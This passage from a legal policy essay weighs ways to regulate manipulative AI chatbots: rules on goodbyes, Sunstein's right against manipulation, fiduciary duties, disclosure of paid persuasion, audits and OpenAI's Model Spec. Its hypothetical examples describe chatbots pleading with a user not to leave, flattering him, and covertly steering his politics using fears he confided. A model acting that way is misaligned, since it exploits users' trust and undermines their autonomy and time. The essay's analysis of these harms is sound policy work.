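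Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* treats the decision as a guide to better drafting, but that guide is hard to apply to chatbots. The pleading chatbot causes lost sleep and hurt feelings, and a statute can't just declare these injuries and leave companies to work out which conduct is forbidden. It has to name the conduct, but if it names particular words, it probably faces strict scrutiny. Three ways of writing a rule about goodbyes show the difficulty.

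| Rule | Is it clear? | Does it target a message? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm users' well-being when they leave | No | Possibly, depending on enforcement |
| Do not tell users that the chatbot will be lonely without them | Yes | Yes |
| After a user presses "end for tonight", send nothing until the user returns | Yes | No |

The button matters because a goodbye can be ambiguous. "I should sleep soon" may be a farewell or a complaint about work. The rule would also need an exception for users who seem to be saying goodbye before a suicide attempt. That exception would depend on what the user and chatbot had said, but a court could probably justify it easily.

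European courts also expect a law that restricts speech to be clear enough for people to foresee its consequences. They accept more general wording than American courts do, so a European legislature could more easily ban manipulation in broad terms and leave the details to regulators.

### A right not to be manipulated

*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but is more cautious about a legal one. Sunstein sees a serious risk that such a law would be vague, and that it would be overbroad, covering a lot of legitimate speech. He would therefore start with particular practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) compares the worst manipulation to stealing, which the law should forbid whether the thief uses force, lies or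 manipulation.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that a hidden term is already fraud. Sunstein replied that a term that is present but hard to find may be manipulation without being fraud. Suppose Neil's free trial becomes a $20 subscription, and the only notice is four screens deep in the settings. Consumer agencies can already act against this kind of design. A new right would mainly let Neil bring a claim himself.

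It matters more that Sunstein includes time, because American law hardly protects it. His proposal could cover an app that secretly timed its messages for the evenings when Neil was least able to stop talking. It is less clear that the proposal would cover an app that openly pleaded with him to stay, since Sunstein's examples mostly involve something hidden.

The comparison with theft does not work for beliefs. A thief gains what the victim loses, but the company doesn't acquire Neil's old politics when he changes party, and he may prefer his new ones. Sunstein, when asked which manipulation most endangers America, named political information that makes it hard to see what the world is like. Yet he wants to leave plenty of room for ordinary social media posts and would not go far beyond existing categories such as libel and fraud. The legal right he proposes would therefore initially do little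 about the danger he considers greatest.

That restraint is sensible. A ban on hidden charges is clear, and commercial speech has weaker constitutional protection than political speech. A general right to sue over influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's reflection would be at least as vague as California's rule on well-being. A politician could use it to sue a charity whose photographs of hungry children embarrassed the government.

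### A duty of loyalty

The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client. Clients have to reveal sensitive information and can't easily check the professional's work, and Balkin argues that users depend on online companies in a similar way. The companies' duties would be lighter than a doctor's. They could still profit from users' data, but they could not win users' trust and then use what they learned to harm them.

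This proposal would cover more of the unrecognised injuries than a right against hidden charges would. The tailored chatbot serves its maker's political aim by using a fear that Neil confided, which looks disloyal even though its arguments are true. Persistent flattery could also breach the duty, since a loyal adviser sometimes has to disagree. A doctor normally can't drop a patient without reasonable notice, and a similar duty could apply to a company that retires a companion overnight.

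Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Balkin answers that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, and that the law would include their duties to users. That deals with the formal conflict but does less about the practical one, because a company funded by advertising earns more when people stay online and reveal more about themselves. Khan and Pozen also feared that a flexible duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract legislators from reducing their power.

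Their criticism applies best to free chatbots that carry advertisements. If Neil pays $20 a month however long he talks, an extra hour uses computing power and brings the company no direct revenue. But the company still wants him to renew, and attachment may persuade him to.

A duty of loyalty also has the problem Smith found in "best interests". A judge with evidence about Neil and the company could decide whether it had been loyal to him, much as courts do with lawyers and trustees. A company designing a chatbot for ten million people would know much less about what loyalty required. On free speech, Balkin argues that the state may regulate what fiduciaries say to their clients more than it may regulate public debate. *Chiles* weakens that argument, because the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to limits on what a counsellor said to clients. A duty not to use or disclose confidences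 for certain purposes would be safer from a free speech challenge than a duty to give loyal advice, though *Sorrell* could still be used to challenge limits on using data to persuade.

The duty could also encourage the paternalism that Berlin feared. Someone has to decide what is in Neil's interest when he asks about immigration. If the company decides, it could steer him and claim to be acting loyally. If a regulator decides, the company has a reason to give whatever answers the regulator prefers.

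### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

A disclosure law could require a company to tell users when its chatbot has instructions to promote a product, candidate or policy, or when anyone has paid for that promotion. The notice might read, "This chatbot has instructions to argue for lower taxes." Such a law would directly address hidden steering, even by companies that may fall outside deception law because they never promised to be impartial.

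A duty to disclose is clear if it applies only to an instruction or a payment. It would be much less clear if companies had to disclose any "persuasive tendency", because every useful answer may persuade somebody. Mei warns that courts may treat a duty to disclose how a platform makes recommendations as compelled speech. A required notice about payment is more likely to survive in court. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules requiring political advertisements to identify who was responsible for them. A duty to disclose an unpaid editorial preference would be harder to defend, because newspapers don't have to print a statement of their politics above every article.

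Disclosure would also offer only modest protection, since some people in the voter experiments changed their minds even though they knew the AI's aim. A notice would not reveal a bias that a model picked up in training without its developer's knowledge. A company could evade the rule by telling its chatbot to be "thorough about the benefits of low taxes". A hostile government could also abuse disclosure by attaching alarming political labels only to companies whose answers it disliked, so the statute would have to use the same words for every aim.

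### Rules that ignore viewpoint

Legislatures could also regulate a chatbot's design, or the goals its developer trains it to pursue, regardless of the opinions it expresses. They could require companies to honour a bedtime the user has set, stop rewarding models for longer conversations, or give 60 days' notice before withdrawing a companion, so that users have time to export their conversations and get used to the idea. Do and colleagues found that companies often gave too little notice, so a minimum period would change current practice.

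These rules would cover lost time and abrupt withdrawal without requiring anyone to value a friendship with software. They could also reduce flattery by requiring developers to test whether their models praise bad answers more when users approve of them, and to correct the training if they do. That rule would apply equally to flattery of left-wing and right-wing opinions. But it would come closer to regulating speech than a bedtime rule would, because its purpose is to change what the model tells people.

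The Ninth Circuit's decision offers some guidance on drafting. Smith refused to block the whole Act just because it applied to services that children were likely to use. A company could sometimes tell whether its service met that test from data about its audience, without judging its own content. California said that the Act might also cover ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps. NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content and had not shown how the Act affected other companies, so it could not get the entire Act struck down. A rule on alerts that covered every kind of app would likewise be harder to strike down entirely than one that singled out companion chatbots, though a chatbot company could still argue that the rule was unconstitutional as applied to it.

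Courts apply strict scrutiny even to a neutrally worded law if its justification depends on the content of the speech. Legislators who limited training for engagement to protect sleep could explain the rule without mentioning opinions. But the same rule would be at serious risk of being struck down if they said its purpose was to stop chatbots from turning young voters against their party. Mei expects courts to treat many duties to redesign platforms as interference with editorial judgment, whatever the justification.

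Enforcement can also be abused. An inspector with access to training records could investigate one company repeatedly and leave its rivals alone. A fixed inspection schedule and a published test that every company has to pass would reduce that risk.

### Audits of persuasive effects

Of these proposals, only audits could detect opinions growing more alike, because no individual user can see that happening. An auditor could regularly repeat Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, which compared people who had discussed policies with a chatbot to a control group.

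Suppose an auditor tests whether a chatbot shifts opinions on a 100-point scale, and the answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift at the usual level of statistical significance, the auditor needs about 1,100 people in each group. Detecting a one-point shift takes about 9,800 in each, because the number required rises ninefold when the effect is a third as large. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers. But if the auditor tested 20 issues separately, on average one would show a significant shift by chance even if the chatbot had no effect.

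American companies could object to having to write the report. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked another part of California's design code, which required companies to assess the risks their services posed to children and plan how to reduce them. According to Smith, the requirement regulated the companies' own speech, partly because they had to consider harmful content. An audit law would be safer if independent researchers ran a standard experiment and published the figures, so that no company had to give an opinion on whether it was harming people.

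Deciding how to act on an audit's results is harder. If a chatbot moves people two points towards supporting higher taxes, it may be biased, or it may have told them something they didn't know. An official who ordered the company to reduce that shift to zero would impose a political balance, which *Moody* forbids. Audits should therefore set no pass mark for how far a chatbot shifts opinions. Their results would help users, journalists and researchers, and could reveal secret steering that broke some other rule. But they would not give Neil a remedy, and officials could use even published figures as a pretext for pressuring a company privately.

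### The case against new law

Opponents of new legislation have a serious argument that even an excellently drafted law would give officials a say over which kinds of influence are legitimate, and that officials could expand this power later. Barthold places the alarm about AI in a long series of panics over new communications technologies, and quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark that America's founders "did not trust any government to separate the true from the false". The worry is concrete because the Trump administration would enforce any new federal law on manipulation. Mei, who favours rebuilding free speech law to permit more regulation, describes how that administration promised to restore free speech, then excluded the Associated Press from press events over its choice of place names and started deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over what they had said online.

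Users also have a right to listen to persuasive machines. Sunstein told Cowen that AI has no more free speech rights than a talking vacuum cleaner, but that a law against asking Grok about Israel would violate the rights of the person asking. He thought even a content-neutral ban, such as one on using Grok between one and five in the morning, would be hard to justify. Neil might learn more about immigration from a chatbot that argues hard than from one an anxious company has trained to be bland.

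Finally, fraud and tort law already cover the most serious injuries, and judges can adapt them as cases arise. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly changed anyone's mind, so legislating now might create a real risk of censorship to prevent a harm that is small or doesn't exist.

These arguments are convincing against a law on belief shaping, because the evidence of lasting harm is thin and no official could enforce such a law without judging opinions. The arguments are less convincing against a law that lets users stop a conversation. Barthold cites Martin v. Struthers (1943), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had rung doorbells to hand out leaflets in an Ohio town. The Court objected that the town had decided for every householder, but added that a town could punish people who called at a home after the occupant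 had made clear they were unwelcome. Neil does much the same as that occupant when he presses "end for tonight". A law that makes the company respect his choice protects him as a listener, because he decides when to listen and can start again whenever he likes.

Fraud and tort law are not enough either for someone who has lost time or a companion but no money or health. Judges could extend those doctrines, but a company would then learn what it had done wrong only after a lawsuit. A statute with a fixed notice period is more predictable for both sides. Legislation is easiest to justify for these narrow rules and for the disclosure of paid persuasion, because a court can enforce them without deciding whether Neil was right to be persuaded.

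### What developers promise

Developers can go further than legislators, because the First Amendment doesn't stop a company from telling its own chatbot to present both sides. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose, and act for themselves".

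*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that addresses several of Neil's problems. It warns against models that optimise for immediate approval or privately decide what a person "really" wants. A model may suggest that someone will regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to that person. If a chatbot followed this advice when Neil wanted to stop talking to his sister, it might ask how he would feel about it in a month instead of telling him she owed him an apology.

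The Model Spec is still a poor substitute for a legal right. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully live up to it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, described measuring compliance with test prompts the company had collected itself. Neil cannot see the training records he would need to check the results, and the Model Spec gives him no compensation if a model does not follow it. It also does not bind other companies, including whichever one makes his companion app.

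OpenAI can change the document whenever it likes. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision lets users override a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which they previously could not. The change may matter little in practice, and giving users more control can serve their agency, but the company needed nobody's consent to make it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists keeping the company's "license to operate" among its goals, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. Those goals may coincide while the public is worried about manipulation and diverge when it loses interest. On Pettit's view of freedom, Neil would still depend on the goodwill of a powerful company, however well it treated him.

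A legislature could make such promises more reliable without writing them itself. It could require companies to publish their rules on persuasion, give notice before weakening them and let independent researchers test whether their models comply. Deception law already gives regulators some power over companies that break specific public promises, but a statement of what a company hopes its models will do is harder to enforce. If every promise became enforceable, companies would have a reason to promise less, so the law would probably still need a few minimum duties, such as respecting a user's decision to end a conversation.
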